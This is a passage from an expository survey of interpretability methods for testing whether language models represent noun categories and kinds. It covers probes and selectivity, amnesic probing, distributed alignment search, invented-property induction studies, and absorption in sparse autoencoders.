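Suppose a probe for "living thing" scores 97% on the true labels and 92% when we assign each noun's label by coin toss. Its selectivity, the difference between these scores, is 5 points. The probe can learn to group "tiger" with "teapot" almost as well as with "otter", so its 97% isn't good evidence that the model groups living things together. It isn't evidence against this either, because a probe may memorize nouns even when the model's states also contain a simple pattern that it could have used.

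Common nouns are a harder case than parts of speech. "Run" can be a noun or a verb, so a probe that memorizes words and ignores context will get some parts of speech wrong. But "tiger" names a living thing in nearly every sentence, so a probe could label nouns almost perfectly from a memorized list. Like the random labels, the true labels are fixed for each noun. They differ only in following a pattern across nouns.

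Researchers can test for the pattern using nouns left out of the probe's training, such as "otter", because the probe can't have memorized their labels. But random labels are not a useful control in this test, because nothing about "otter" could predict a coin toss. Every probe's accuracy on random labels falls to 50%, however much it can memorize. If a probe scores 95% on the true labels, its selectivity, the difference between the two accuracies, is 45 points, which gives no information beyond the 95%.

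Barez and colleagues treat high selectivity as a sign that the states genuinely encode the property. For new nouns that is right in a weak sense, since the probe must have found some regularity. But the regularity might already be present in static word vectors, which a much simpler program can compute from word counts, so the useful comparison is with those vectors. If static vectors score 93% on the same new nouns, the model's hidden states have added only two points. Hewitt and Liang found a similarly small difference in ELMo. A linear probe identified parts of speech with 96.6% accuracy from ELMo's second layer, and with 96.3% accuracy from an untrained network on top of ELMo's static vectors.

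Even with familiar words, selectivity can be misleading. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probing method that scored 74% on random part-of-speech labels, less than 20 points below its score on real ones. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, it was the least selective method in the study, although a different test had suggested the opposite. The measure is based on the assumption that success on random labels is due to the probe alone, but a model's states also contribute if they make words very easy to tell apart.

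### Frequency and similarity

Testing a probe on new nouns doesn't rule out every shortcut. If the living things on the list happen to be rarer words than the artefacts, a probe could do well by detecting rare words. The simplest solution is to match the two groups for frequency. When matching isn't possible, a control used in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) could help. The suspected shortcut there was a state's position in a chain of reasoning, so the researchers shuffled the true labels among states at the same position and trained a second probe on the shuffled labels. With nouns, one could shuffle "living" and "not living" among words of about the same frequency. If a probe trained on the shuffled labels did nearly as well as the real one, frequency would explain most of the score.

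Similarity is harder to control. A probe trained on "leopard" will probably classify "jaguar" correctly because the two words' vectors are close together, even if it hasn't learned a general distinction between living and nonliving things. A better test leaves whole branches of the classification out of the training data. The researcher might train the probe on mammals and furniture, then test it on insects, trees and vehicles. Success would show that the states for beetles and oaks share something with those for mammals that the states for trucks lack, but not that the model uses this shared feature.

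### Removing the information

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) remove the information a probe finds to test whether the model uses it. They train a linear probe, remove the directions it relies on, train another probe on what is left, and repeat until no linear probe does better than always guessing the most common label. Then they check how well the model predicts words from the altered states.

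Any deletion might damage a model, so they also delete the same number of random directions. A second control gives the deleted property back as an explicit label and retrains the last step of the model. If performance recovers, the loss of that property was probably what did the damage. These are some of the results for BERT's final layer:

| Deleted property | Probe accuracy before deletion | Word prediction before | After deletion | After random deletion |
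|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 94.1% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

The last row is the important one for anyone who relies on probes. A probe could tell quite well where phrases start, yet BERT did just as well at predicting words without that information. Over the six properties they tested, there was no significant correlation between a probe's accuracy and the damage from deleting what it found. (BERT could see the words it was predicting, which is why it started at 94%. When the researchers hid the words, deleting phrase starts cost it less than one point.)

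None of these properties is a kind, but the method would work for "living thing". It should be easier, because a property with two labels usually takes up fewer directions than one with 45. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) found two methods that delete a property with less damage to other information. One, mean projection, removes the direction that separates the average state for living things from the average state for everything else. A researcher could do this to the state for "tiger" and then ask the model whether tigers breathe, whether they are striped and whether a mechanic can repair one. If only the answers about breathing and repair got worse, that would be good evidence that the model uses the category. If the answer about stripes also got worse, the deletion probably removed more than the category.

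### Passing animacy from a verb to a noun

Some causal evidence already exists for a category close to "living thing". *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle, 2026) compared sentences like "The bridge was inspected by the", which calls for someone like an engineer, with sentences like "The bridge was flooded by the", which calls for something like a storm. For each sentence, the researchers subtracted the model's average score for over 400 inanimate nouns from its average score for over 400 nouns for people. Four models preferred the right group in both sentences for 45% to 50% of pairs, compared with 25% for guessing. The researchers then studied only the pairs that a model got right.

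They then ran the "flooded" sentence while copying in activity from the "inspected" sentence, along selected connections between the model's parts. They measured how far this moved the model's preference:

recovery = (score after copying − score for "flooded") / (score for "inspected" − score for "flooded")

Qwen 3 4B reached 85% recovery with under 2% of its connections, and the other models needed between 7% and 13%. Disabling the 20 most important connections reduced recovery to below 10% in every model, while disabling random ones reduced it much less. These models therefore use information about animacy to choose the next noun.

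It is less clear that the information is about a kind. All the animate nouns were words for people, such as "officer" and "farmer", so the models might have distinguished people from everything else, including other animals. The models also drew the distinction from the verb, before producing any noun. When Punzo and colleagues changed both the sentences and the possible answers, using proper names instead of common nouns, the full models were still right 84% to 94% of the time, but the connections the researchers had identified were right only 5% to 52% of the time. They conclude that they found one mechanism for animacy, not the only one, and suggest testing with new words and better controls for frequency.

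### Swapping part of a state

Deleting "living" from a state shows what happens without the information, but a more precise test replaces it with different information. The difficulty is finding the right part of the state to replace. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, explain the problem with a tiny network. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and should answer yes only if both are 1. It computes two hidden numbers:

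h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

It answers yes if h₁ + h₂ is more than 1.8, which always gives the right answer. When both inputs are 1, for instance, the sum is 0.60 + 1.28 = 1.88.

Suppose we think h₁ represents the first input. We run the network on (0, 1), where it should answer no, and replace h₁ with its value from a run on (1, 1). If we are right, the network should now answer yes, as though its first input were 1. But the sum is only 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so it still answers no. The swap fails because each hidden number mixes the two inputs. Rotating the pair (h₁, h₂) by 20 degrees gives exactly x₁ and x₂. If we copy x₁ from the (1, 1) run instead and rotate back, the sum is 1.88 and the network answers yes.

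Distributed alignment search looks for such a rotation in a real model. The researcher starts with a hypothesis, for example that the model works out whether one noun falls under another before it answers a question about them. The search then takes four steps:

1. Run the model on a base question and a source question, and take the hidden state from each at the same layer and token.
2. Rotate both states, copy some of the rotated numbers from the source to the base, and rotate back.
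3. Let the model finish answering the base question, and compare its answer with the one the hypothesis predicts.
4. Adjust the rotation to make the predicted answers more likely, without changing the model's weights.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of swaps that give the predicted answer on new questions. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) extends the search so that it also learns how many numbers to copy.

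Since the search trains the rotation to succeed, it can find structure that isn't there, much as a probe can memorize. Geiger and colleagues ran the search on untrained networks and found that the learned rotation could partly control the networks' answers if the hidden layer was large enough.

Even a perfect score can be misleading, as one of their experiments on nouns shows. They took a version of BERT trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, such as whether "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" implies "A man is talking to someone in a car". The search found a part of the state that seemed to encode whether the first noun entails the second, with 100% accuracy. But the researchers found that this part split almost perfectly into two smaller parts, one for the identity of each word. BERT seemed to be storing "taxi" and "car", not the fact that taxis are cars. The same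 didn't happen with a small network that they trained to judge whether two pairs of objects were alike, meaning that the objects matched in both pairs or in neither. They couldn't split that network's representation of whether a pair matched into the identities of the objects.

### Penguins, bees and daxable birds

*Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models* (Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra, 2024) uses distributed alignment search to study how models extend a property from a category to its members. The models answer questions like "Given that birds are daxable, is it true that robins are daxable?" "Daxable" is an invented word, so a model can't already know the answer and has to rely on what it has learned about birds and robins.

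A model asked whether a property of birds extends to robins could check whether robins are birds, or just whether they are similar to birds. The same question arises about people. The psychologist Steven Sloman found in 1998 that people were more willing to extend a property from birds to robins than from birds to penguins, even though they agreed that penguins are birds.

To separate the two explanations, Rodriguez and colleagues combined 2,016 true pairs, such as bird and robin, with an equal number of false ones, half of them as similar as possible and half as different as possible. They measured similarity with vectors fitted to people's choices of the odd one out among three objects, and separately with vectors computed from text for each sense of a word. By the first measure, a bee is more similar to a bird (0.92) than a penguin is (0.82).

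The four models they tested answered 79% to 90% of the questions correctly, depending on the model and the set of pairs. When the question switched to a different invented property halfway through, they usually answered no, so they weren't just agreeing whenever the nouns matched. But similarity affected their answers too. Gemma 2 9B gave these relative probabilities of "yes" when the premise was about garden tools:

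| Second noun | A garden tool? | Similarity to "garden tool" | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| shovel | yes | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| hose | yes | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| spear | no | 0.81 | 0.55 |
| ham | no | 0.13 | 0.01 |

The researchers then searched for a part of the model's state that encodes whether the second noun falls under the first. For example, they might copy this part from the question about birds and robins into one about fruit and puppies, which should change the answer about puppies from no to yes. The swaps worked best in the middle layers at the last token of the second noun, and in later layers at the end of the question. They worked badly at the first noun, where the models hadn't yet read the second.

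As a control, they replaced "yes" and "no" with the irrelevant words "chart" and "view". The search always did worse with these labels, so its flexibility alone doesn't explain its success with "yes" and "no".

The most informative test used misleading pairs, in which the second noun either belongs to the category but isn't much like it, or is like it but doesn't belong. The researchers trained the rotation on all kinds of pairs, so that only the true classification could explain all the answers, and then tested it on the misleading ones. The table gives the best interchange accuracy for each model:

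| Model | People's similarity: all pairs | Misleading pairs | Text similarity: all pairs | Misleading pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 80% | 63% | 86% | 81% |
| Mistral 7B | 83% | 65% | 88% | 85% |
| Llama 3 8B | 80% | 63% | 87% | 82% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 85% | 67% | 90% | 85% |

Misleading pairs changed the result, which should not have happened if the part Rodriguez and colleagues found encoded only the classification. They conclude that classification and similarity are fundamentally entangled in the models. They got a similar result when they trained the rotation only on easy pairs, where classification and similarity agree and the rotation could have relied on either. It then did substantially worse on misleading pairs at every place they tried.

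The size of the drop depends on how similarity is measured. It is 17 or 18 points when the measure comes from people's judgements, but only three to five when it comes from text. The drop may also reflect the models' own mistakes, because the researchers counted a swap as successful only if the model gave the correct answer according to the classification. If a model wrongly extends the property "daxable" from birds to bees, a swap could transfer the model's conclusion exactly and still count as a failure. The accuracies for all pairs are close to the models' own accuracy on the questions, which suggests that many of the failures are of this kind. On this reading, the search found the judgement that the model uses, but that judgement depends partly on similarity.

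The models also differ in how sensitive they are to the direction of an "is a" relation. The researchers took swaps that had changed an answer to yes and reversed the nouns, so that a question might be whether birds are daxable given that robins are. With swaps at the second noun, the answer still changed to yes over 70% of the time in Gemma 2 2B, but less than 10% in Gemma 2 9B. The smaller model seems to be sensitive to whether the nouns are related, and the larger one also to which is more general. Reasoning from robins to birds isn't always a mistake, since people do it too, but the inference is weaker than from birds to robins. A different prompt made Gemma 2 2B much more sensitive to direction, so the difference between the models may be due as much to the prompt as to their size.

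These results are the best evidence so far that models use category information about real nouns. The evidence would be stronger if someone repeated Geiger and colleagues' last step and tried to split the relevant part of the state into two word identities.

### Learning a hidden classification

Nobody knows exactly what a model has read about robins, so it is hard to tell whether it infers that robins are daxable or relies on the words that appear near "robin" in text. *Latent Taxonomies* (Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues, October 2026) avoided this problem by inventing both the things and their properties. It studies property induction, in which people who learn that robins have a certain bone expect sparrows to have it too, but are less sure about whales.

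The researchers made up eight entities and arranged them in a tree. The entities form four pairs, the pairs form two groups of four, and the two groups join at the top. Each point where branches meet has two properties, which every entity below it inherits. Two members of a pair therefore share six properties, entities in the same group but different pairs share four, and entities in different groups share two. The training text never mentions the groups. It contains only sentences such as "bisder chubbles bragely", in 30 different forms, one of which begins with "Research confirms that".

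One entity then gets an extra property, which its partner never appears with. Each of the six entities outside the pair also gets an extra property of its own. The question is which of these properties the model will extend to the partner:

induction advantage = log p(partner's extra property) − average log p(the other extra properties)

Each p is the probability the model assigns to a property after the name of the entity being tested. If it assigns 2% to the partner's extra property and 1% to each of the others, the advantage is log 2, or about 0.69. The researchers matched how often the facts appeared and how many tokens the competing words had, so neither could produce the advantage. They repeated the main experiments with three completely different sets of names and properties.

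The researchers continued the normal training of partly trained models from two open families, Pythia (70 million to 2.8 billion parameters) and OLMo 2 (1 and 7 billion), for 10,000 steps. For the first 5,000 steps, they mixed in the invented sentences, which made up about 2% to 4% of the tokens. The models' only task was to predict the next token.

Both Pythia 160M and OLMo 2 1B learned to extend properties along the hidden tree. They gave the highest probability to facts stated in the text, a lower probability to the extra property of an entity's partner, and a much lower one to the extra properties of more distant entities. The difference between near and distant entities disappeared when the researchers removed the shared properties and kept only the extra ones. This control shows that the models grouped the entities by their shared properties and not by some accident of their names.

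The tree also appeared in the hidden states. The researchers paired up the entities with the most similar states, then paired up the pairs, and so on. This gave the right tree for OLMo 2 1B and a nearly right one for Pythia 160M. The method always produces a balanced tree, so only the arrangement of the names is evidence. Eight names can be arranged in such a tree in 315 ways, and the method didn't find the right arrangement before the models had read the invented sentences.

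The effect increased with the amount of ordinary training beforehand but was weaker in larger models. With the same invented text, the advantage was greatest in the smallest Pythia model and greater in the 1B version of OLMo 2 than in the 7B version. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that a large model can memorize each fact separately, so it has less need to store what the entities have in common. In line with this, larger Pythia models learned the facts faster but were slower to extend properties to partners.

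The result shows that a model can remember facts about a group very well without extending them to the group's other members. It doesn't show that larger models are worse at categories in general. Developers normally train larger models on more text, but the researchers kept the amount of invented text fixed. They also used the learning rate from each model's original training, so size may not have been the only difference between the models.

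Within a few hundred training steps of the last invented sentence, the models had also lost much of both the facts and the tendency to generalize from them. When training instead continued with a new tree that regrouped the same names, the models learned it less well than models that had never seen the old one. In a further experiment, Pythia 1B and OLMo 2 1B learned only the shared properties in training and first saw the extra ones in a prompt. They still extended the extra properties to the right entity, unless the prompt contained enough examples of a different grouping, in which case they followed that grouping.

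### From invented names to real nouns

*Latent Taxonomies* supports the claim that next-token prediction can produce category-based generalization without labeled categories. It provides less evidence about whether the categories are kinds. In the invented world, two entities belong to the same category exactly to the extent that they share properties, so a model that extends properties to similar things would pass every test. Rodriguez and colleagues needed penguins and bees to separate membership from similarity, but the eight entities in the invented world include no comparable cases.

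Sobotka and colleagues say that a label like "is an animal" would be just another shared property in their design. That fits some categories, but people often think a robin has its feathers and bones because it is a bird. To test whether a model treats categories this way, the researchers would need an entity that shares most of its properties with one group while the text says it belongs to another.

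The grammar of the invented sentences is also a problem. English doesn't allow "Dog barks", so in a sentence like "bisder chubbles bragely", the word "bisder" reads as a proper name, like "Fido", or as a noun for a substance, like "gold". The models may have learned about eight individuals in groups rather than eight kinds within larger kinds. Repeating the experiment with "bisders chubble bragely" would be easy.

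The study also measured the models' states and answers without changing one to see its effect on the other. Both follow the tree, but the arrangement of the states might not produce the answers. The researchers could test this by moving one entity's state towards another branch and checking whether the model then gives that entity the properties of its new neighbours.

A researcher could also combine the two approaches with real animals. Otters belong to the same family as weasels, but they live more like beavers, which are rodents. The researcher could train a model on text that gives otters an invented hormone, see whether the model extends it more to weasels or to beavers, and then swap the part of the model's internal state for otters that seems to encode their family to see whether the answer changes. The test should also include an invented habit, because people use different categories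 for different kinds of facts. As Rodriguez and colleagues note, people may extend a fact about anatomy from bears to whales, since both are mammals, but a fact about hunting from tigers to eagles. If a model extended the hormone to weasels and the habit to beavers, overall similarity couldn't explain its answers. This comparison isn't possible with "daxable", because there is no way to tell whether being daxable is more like having a hormone or a habit.

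## Do learned features correspond to kinds?

A probe can only find a category that a researcher has labelled in advance, while a sparse autoencoder finds features without labels. Even so, because of how training produces these features, it is risky to conclude that a model has its own category of dogs from a feature that is active on passages about dogs and on little else. It is also risky to treat the full list of features as a list of the kinds the model recognizes.

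### From hidden states to labelled features

The encoder of a sparse autoencoder computes the feature strengths z from a hidden state x, and the dictionary turns them into the approximate copy x̂:

strengths: z = ReLU(Ex + e)

copy: x̂ = Dz + b

E and D are tables of weights, e and b are lists of constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of D is one dictionary vector. Training minimizes the average of this loss over a very large number of hidden states:

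loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the strengths)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is the sparsity penalty. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a less accurate reconstruction. Training could lower the penalty without reducing the number of active features by making the strengths tiny and the dictionary vectors very long, so researchers often fix each vector's length at 1. Some designs drop the penalty and keep only the largest strengths.

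*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) compared dictionaries of 65,536 features for one layer of Gemma 2 2B. With about 40 features active per token, a standard design reproduced 72% of the variation in the layer's states, and its features didn't capture the other 28%.

A feature's label is based on the passages where the feature is strongest. Bussmann and colleagues automated the labeling for 1,000 features per dictionary by having GPT-4o mini describe each feature, then tested whether a model could use the description to predict where the feature would be active. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a label describes a set of examples rather than a vector. The set may not match any human category. In the paper's illustration,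 several features cover all the tigers, but one of those features also covers cars.

The strongest examples also don't show everything a feature responds to. If the top twenty passages are all about dogs, we know that the feature is strong for some dogs, but not whether it is active for other dogs or for other animals. A feature for poodles or for pets might have the same top twenty.

### Splitting

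A small dictionary might have one "animal" feature where a wider one has separate features for dogs, cats and birds. Researchers call this feature splitting. Bussmann and colleagues give the example of a punctuation feature that splits into features for commas, periods and question marks. The sparsity penalty encourages this, because it is smaller when a single "comma" feature is active than when "punctuation" and "comma" are both active. The vector for each punctuation mark still includes the general punctuation direction, but no feature stands for punctuation as such.

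*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) shows that features can continue to split until every hidden state has its own dictionary vector. We therefore can't learn how many kinds of dog a model recognizes by counting its dog features, because the count depends on the dictionary width the researcher chose.

Splitting does little harm if researchers notice it. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found one feature for words starting with a capital L and another for words starting with a small l, which together identify the letter well. Features for dogs, cats and birds could similarly replace a single "animal" feature if someone knows to group them.

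### Absorption

Absorption, which Chanin and colleagues named, is harder to notice. The dictionary still has an "animal" feature that is active for otters, cows and lizards but not for dogs, because the vector for "dog" already includes the animal direction.

A small calculation shows why training favours this. Let **a** be the direction for "animal" and **d** the direction for "dog", both of length 1 and perpendicular to each other. Suppose that 30% of states are about some other animal and equal **a**, 10% are about a dog and equal **a** + **d**, and the rest contain neither. Here are two dictionaries that copy every state exactly:

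| | Faithful | Absorbed |
|---|---|---|
| Vector for "animal" | **a** | **a** |
| Vector for "dog" | **d** | (**a** + **d**)/√2 |
| Strengths for another animal | animal 1, dog 0 | animal 1, dog 0 |
| Strengths for a dog | animal 1, dog 1 | animal 0, dog √2 |
| Average sum of strengths | 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.50 | 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × √2 ≈ 0.44 |

The division by √2 keeps the combined vector at length 1. Since the reconstruction error is zero either way, the absorbed dictionary has the lower loss. (Chanin and colleagues let the length vary in their proof, which would bring the total down to 0.40.) The encoder can easily turn "animal" off for dogs by taking the dot product of each state with **a** − **d**, which gives 1 for other animals and 0 for dogs.

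The argument doesn't require right angles. Unless **a** and **d** point in the same direction, their sum is shorter than their two lengths added together, so one combined vector has a smaller sparsity penalty. Dorrell proves more generally that an optimal dictionary never has one feature that is active only when another is. Such a dictionary can't have faithful features for both "dog" and "animal", because every dog is an animal. The theorem concerns an idealized dictionary, but Dorrell also checked 3,700 features from a real one for GPT-2. On the kind of text used to train that dictionary, no feature was active only when another was.

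The feature a researcher would label "animal" is then a feature for animals other than dogs. We have no reason to think the model uses such a category, since every state about a dog in the example contains the full animal direction.

Absorption can also be partial. When Chanin and colleagues let the strength of the general property vary slightly in a simulation, its feature usually stayed on in the absorbed cases, but at a strength of about 0.2 instead of 1. A researcher who ignored weak activity would count the feature as off.

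### How often absorption happens

The measurements so far mostly concern spelling, where the right answer is always clear. In one dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues found a feature that was active on most tokens starting with S but not on "short", where a feature for that word was active instead. The "short" feature's vector had only a small component along the direction a probe had found for initial S, but it activated so strongly that it contributed about as much of that direction as the first feature normally did.

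Removing the "short" feature greatly weakened the model's ability to identify S as the first letter of "short". Removing everything in the feature's vector except the S direction had no significant effect. The model was therefore using first-letter information from the "short" feature, even though the feature labelled "starts with S" was off.

To measure how common absorption is, they counted the tokens for which every feature for the initial letter was off and a single other feature was mainly responsible for the model's answer. They then divided by the number of tokens that the probe classified correctly. Absorption occurred in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had released, and was more common in wider and sparser ones. They think their count is probably too low, partly because it misses cases where several other features are jointly responsible for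 the answer.

Bussmann and colleagues report a rate of 0.49 for a standard dictionary with about 40 active features per token. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) gives average scores of 36% and 33% for dictionaries at two layers of the same model, with a large spread around each average. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests, defines a score that also works for partial absorption:

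absorption score = absorbed part / (absorbed part + main part)

Each part is a sum in which each feature contributes its strength times the component of its vector along the probe's direction. For a dog in the calculation above, the absorbed part is √2 × 1/√2 = 1 and the main part is 0, so the score is 1. With the faithful dictionary, the score would be 0.

These rates are for first letters, not kinds. The sparsity penalty should have a similar effect on both, since dogs are always animals just as "dog" always starts with D, but the size of the effect could be quite different. This would be easy to check by training a probe for "animal" on WordNet's nouns and counting the animals on which the dictionary's "animal" feature is off.

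### Dictionaries with a hierarchy built in

Bussmann and colleagues designed the Matryoshka autoencoder, named after Russian nesting dolls, to prevent absorption. Its first 2,048 features must produce a good copy by themselves, as must the first 6,144, and so on up to all 65,536. Suppose "animal" is in the smallest group and "dog" isn't. If "animal" were off for dogs, the smallest group would have nothing to copy those states with, and its squared error would be 2. With "animal" on, the error is 1, so training now penalizes absorption as well as rewarding it.

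On the spelling test, the absorption rate fell from 0.49 to 0.05, but the copy was slightly worse (70% of the variation instead of 72%) and training took about 50% longer. The same improvement appeared in a small model trained on children's stories. A 300-feature dictionary for that model had a feature for female words, including "she", "girl" and "Lily". In a standard dictionary of 1,000 features, the corresponding feature was off for "Lily", which had its own feature. A Matryoshka dictionary of 25,000 features had both a feature for "Lily" and a general feature for female words that was also on for "Lily".

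A general feature without gaps is a better candidate for a kind, but it should also appear whenever someone trains a dictionary on the same model. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) warns that the nested design doesn't guarantee this. If one training run produced "animal" and another produced "pet" and "livestock", we would have little reason to treat either result as the model's own classification.

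*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) builds into a sparse autoencoder the geometry that Park and colleagues found, in which the vector for "corgi" is the vector for "dog" plus another vector. Each general feature has its own small dictionary of narrower features, which can be active only when the general feature is. This design reduced absorption on the spelling test and made the features less dependent on language. Of the eight strongest features at the end of an English sentence, an average of about 3.8 were also among the top eight for its French translation, compared with 3.1 for a standard dictionary.

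The hierarchies it learned aren't always hierarchies of kinds, though. For example, it put "divorce" under "marriage" and "Stanford" under "Bay Area".

Researchers often identify a general feature as the parent of a narrower one by checking that it is active whenever the narrower one is. Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) found in *Tree SAE* that this test can pair unrelated features. A feature for words like "today" and "morning" passed as the parent of a feature for "Republican" and "Democrat" because it was weakly active on those words too. Another feature, with no obvious meaning, was active on a fifth of all tokens and passed as the parent of most features with an obvious meaning.

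As a remedy, they require the parent's vector, as well as the child's, to point towards the direction that a probe finds for the child. A dictionary designed around both conditions produced many more pairs that met them than other designs did, though some of its pairs still failed and many of its features were never active. In their tests, the method from *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), which picks features one at a time to reduce the error left by earlier ones, had more absorption than a standard dictionary.

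### An evaluation of concept hierarchies

Until recently, researchers mostly supported such designs with a few attractive examples. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, June 2026) proposed seven requirements for a good hierarchy and tested six designs against them. The tests used only visual data, so the results are about features for images, not nouns in text.

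| Requirement | Example |
|---|---|
| People can understand each feature | One feature is for tennis |
| Narrow features are more specific | "Tennis serve" is narrower than "tennis" |
| Features under the same parent are similar | "Serve" and "racket" both have to do with tennis |
| A narrow feature implies its parent | "Tennis" is on whenever "tennis racket" is |
| The parent is usually at least as strong | Evidence for a serve is also evidence for tennis |
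| An active parent usually has an active child | "Tennis" usually comes with "racket", "serve" or similar |
| Parent and child strengths rise together | A stronger "racket" goes with a stronger "tennis" |

Even a dictionary that met all seven requirements might not be a taxonomy, since a tennis racket isn't a kind of tennis. But a taxonomy of kinds should meet most of them, and the fourth requirement rules out the absorption in the calculation above.

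A standard dictionary did better than one might expect. About a third of its features fitted into a hierarchy, child features were usually more specific than their parents, and features under the same parent were similar. But parents were rarely active with their children, and when both were active, a stronger child tended to go with a weaker parent. The researchers call this second problem soft absorption. Matryoshka designs reduced the all-or-nothing form of absorption but still had the soft form.

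Only one design, a Matryoshka variant that nests limits on the number of active features, produced many features below the second level. The design by Muchane and colleagues guarantees that a parent feature is active whenever its child is, but here the children were hardly ever more specific than their parents, so forcing features into a tree evidently doesn't make the tree meaningful. Muchane and colleagues found more sensible hierarchies in text, but they relied partly on inspecting examples, so it isn't clear how much of the disagreement is due to the data.

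In one hierarchy, a feature for birds had several types of bird beneath it, but also angels, presumably because of the wings and feathers. As in the seahorse problem, the feature might represent birds and wrongly include angels, or it might correctly represent feathered things with wings. Another feature covered swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards tables. These look quite different, but the image model had learned from captions, and "pool" is a word for more than one of them. If a shared word can group images, it can surely group hidden states in a language model, where the word is part of the input.

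### Missing features and tidy ones

If a dictionary has no "animal" feature, or has one that does not activate for dogs, we can infer very little about the model, because feature splitting or absorption could be the cause.

A neat list of separate animal groups may owe some of its neatness to the sparsity penalty. Dorrell shows that an optimal dictionary easily preserves categories that never overlap, such as "mammal" and "fish", but not a category and its subcategory. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which dictionaries whose vectors had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several common tests. A good score for a "dog" feature therefore means little without a nearly random dictionary's score for comparison.

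A feature's label can also depend on which text the researcher examined. In Dorrell's GPT-2 dictionary, one feature was active for islands and beaches in ordinary web text and inside nested indentation in computer code. Someone who had seen only the web text would have had no reason to doubt the label "islands and beaches".

### What would be a good enough check for a noun?

Defenders of sparse autoencoders can reply that a feature doesn't need a perfect label, because researchers can change it and see what the model does. Anthropic did something like this when it steered a version of Claude, called "Golden Gate Claude", with a single feature. Shi and colleagues reserve the strongest claims about features for those backed by interventions.

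This is a good reply, but turning a feature off can give misleading results because of absorption. Suppose a researcher turns off the "animal" feature while the model is answering a question about a dog. If the feature was already off, nothing changes, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the category. Turning off "dog" instead removes both the animal direction and everything specific to dogs, so a change in the answer doesn't show which of them mattered. Turning the "dog" feature far up can make the model talk about dogs, but that doesn't show that the model relies on the feature when it reads an ordinary sentence about a dog.

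Bussmann and colleagues use a test that goes some way towards what is needed. They remove the features for one class and check that a classifier for that class gets worse while classifiers for other classes don't. But this measures what classifiers can read from the states, not what the model answers. For "dog" and "animal", a sufficient check would have at least five steps:

1. Test when the "dog" feature is active as well as what it is active on. The test should include rare breeds, descriptions that don't use the word, other languages, and misleading cases like "hot dog".
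2. Find the animal direction with a probe, and measure how much of it comes from the "animal" feature and how much from narrower features like "dog" and "poodle".
3. Remove that direction from all of them at once, as Chanin and colleagues did for the letter S with "short". The researcher should add back the part of the state that the dictionary fails to copy, so that a poor copy can't cause the change.
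4. Ask the model whether the dog breathes, whether it has a liver, whether it barks and what letter its name starts with. The first two answers should get worse and the last two shouldn't. Replacing the animal direction with the one for "plant", at a normal strength, should change the answers to those for plants.
5. Repeat the test with dictionaries of other widths and from other training runs, and with random directions of the same size. If the probe's direction works just as well without any dictionary, the evidence for the category is still good, but the dictionary has added nothing to it.

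## Do models separate a kind from its members?

A feature for "bear" might be active on "Bears hibernate", "Some bears hibernate" and "The bear woke" without showing whether the model distinguishes the species from individual bears. "Bears hibernate" gives us reason to expect that an unfamiliar bear will hibernate, and it stays true even if a few bears don't. "Some bears hibernate" gives us much less reason to expect this, and "The bear woke" is about one animal. Because the category is the same in all three sentences, information about it, such as that bears are mammals or resemble badgers, isn't enough for a model to get these differences right. The model also has to represent whether a sentence is about bears in general, some bears, or one bear.

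A model that reads from left to right has the same hidden states at "Bears" in "Bears hibernate" and "Bears raided the camp". Researchers therefore have to compare the states at later words, study the model's answers, or use older models like BERT that also read the words that follow.

### Early studies of nouns in context

Govindarajan, Van Durme and White (2019), in *Decomposing Generalization*, asked people whether each of over 37,000 phrases from English web text referred to a particular thing, to a kind of thing, and to something abstract. People answered each question separately, so a phrase could count as both particular and a kind. They judged "transportation" in "they offered transportation" as referring to a kind but not a particular thing, and "registration" in "Some places do the registration right at the hospital" as referring to both.

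The researchers then trained small networks to predict these judgements from word vectors. Predictions from GloVe's static vectors correlated at 0.33 with people's judgements about kinds, while predictions from ELMo's vectors, which depend on the rest of the sentence, correlated at 0.48. Context helps, as expected if the same noun can refer to a kind in one sentence and a particular thing in another. But predictions from grammatical clues alone, such as determiners and parts of speech, correlated at 0.42, and adding these clues to ELMo's vectors improved the predictions very little, so much of the useful information in ELMo's vectors may have been grammatical.

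Disagreement in the human judgements also limited how well any method could do. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, people who were fully confident in their answers scored 0.77 for particular things but only 0.51 for kinds.

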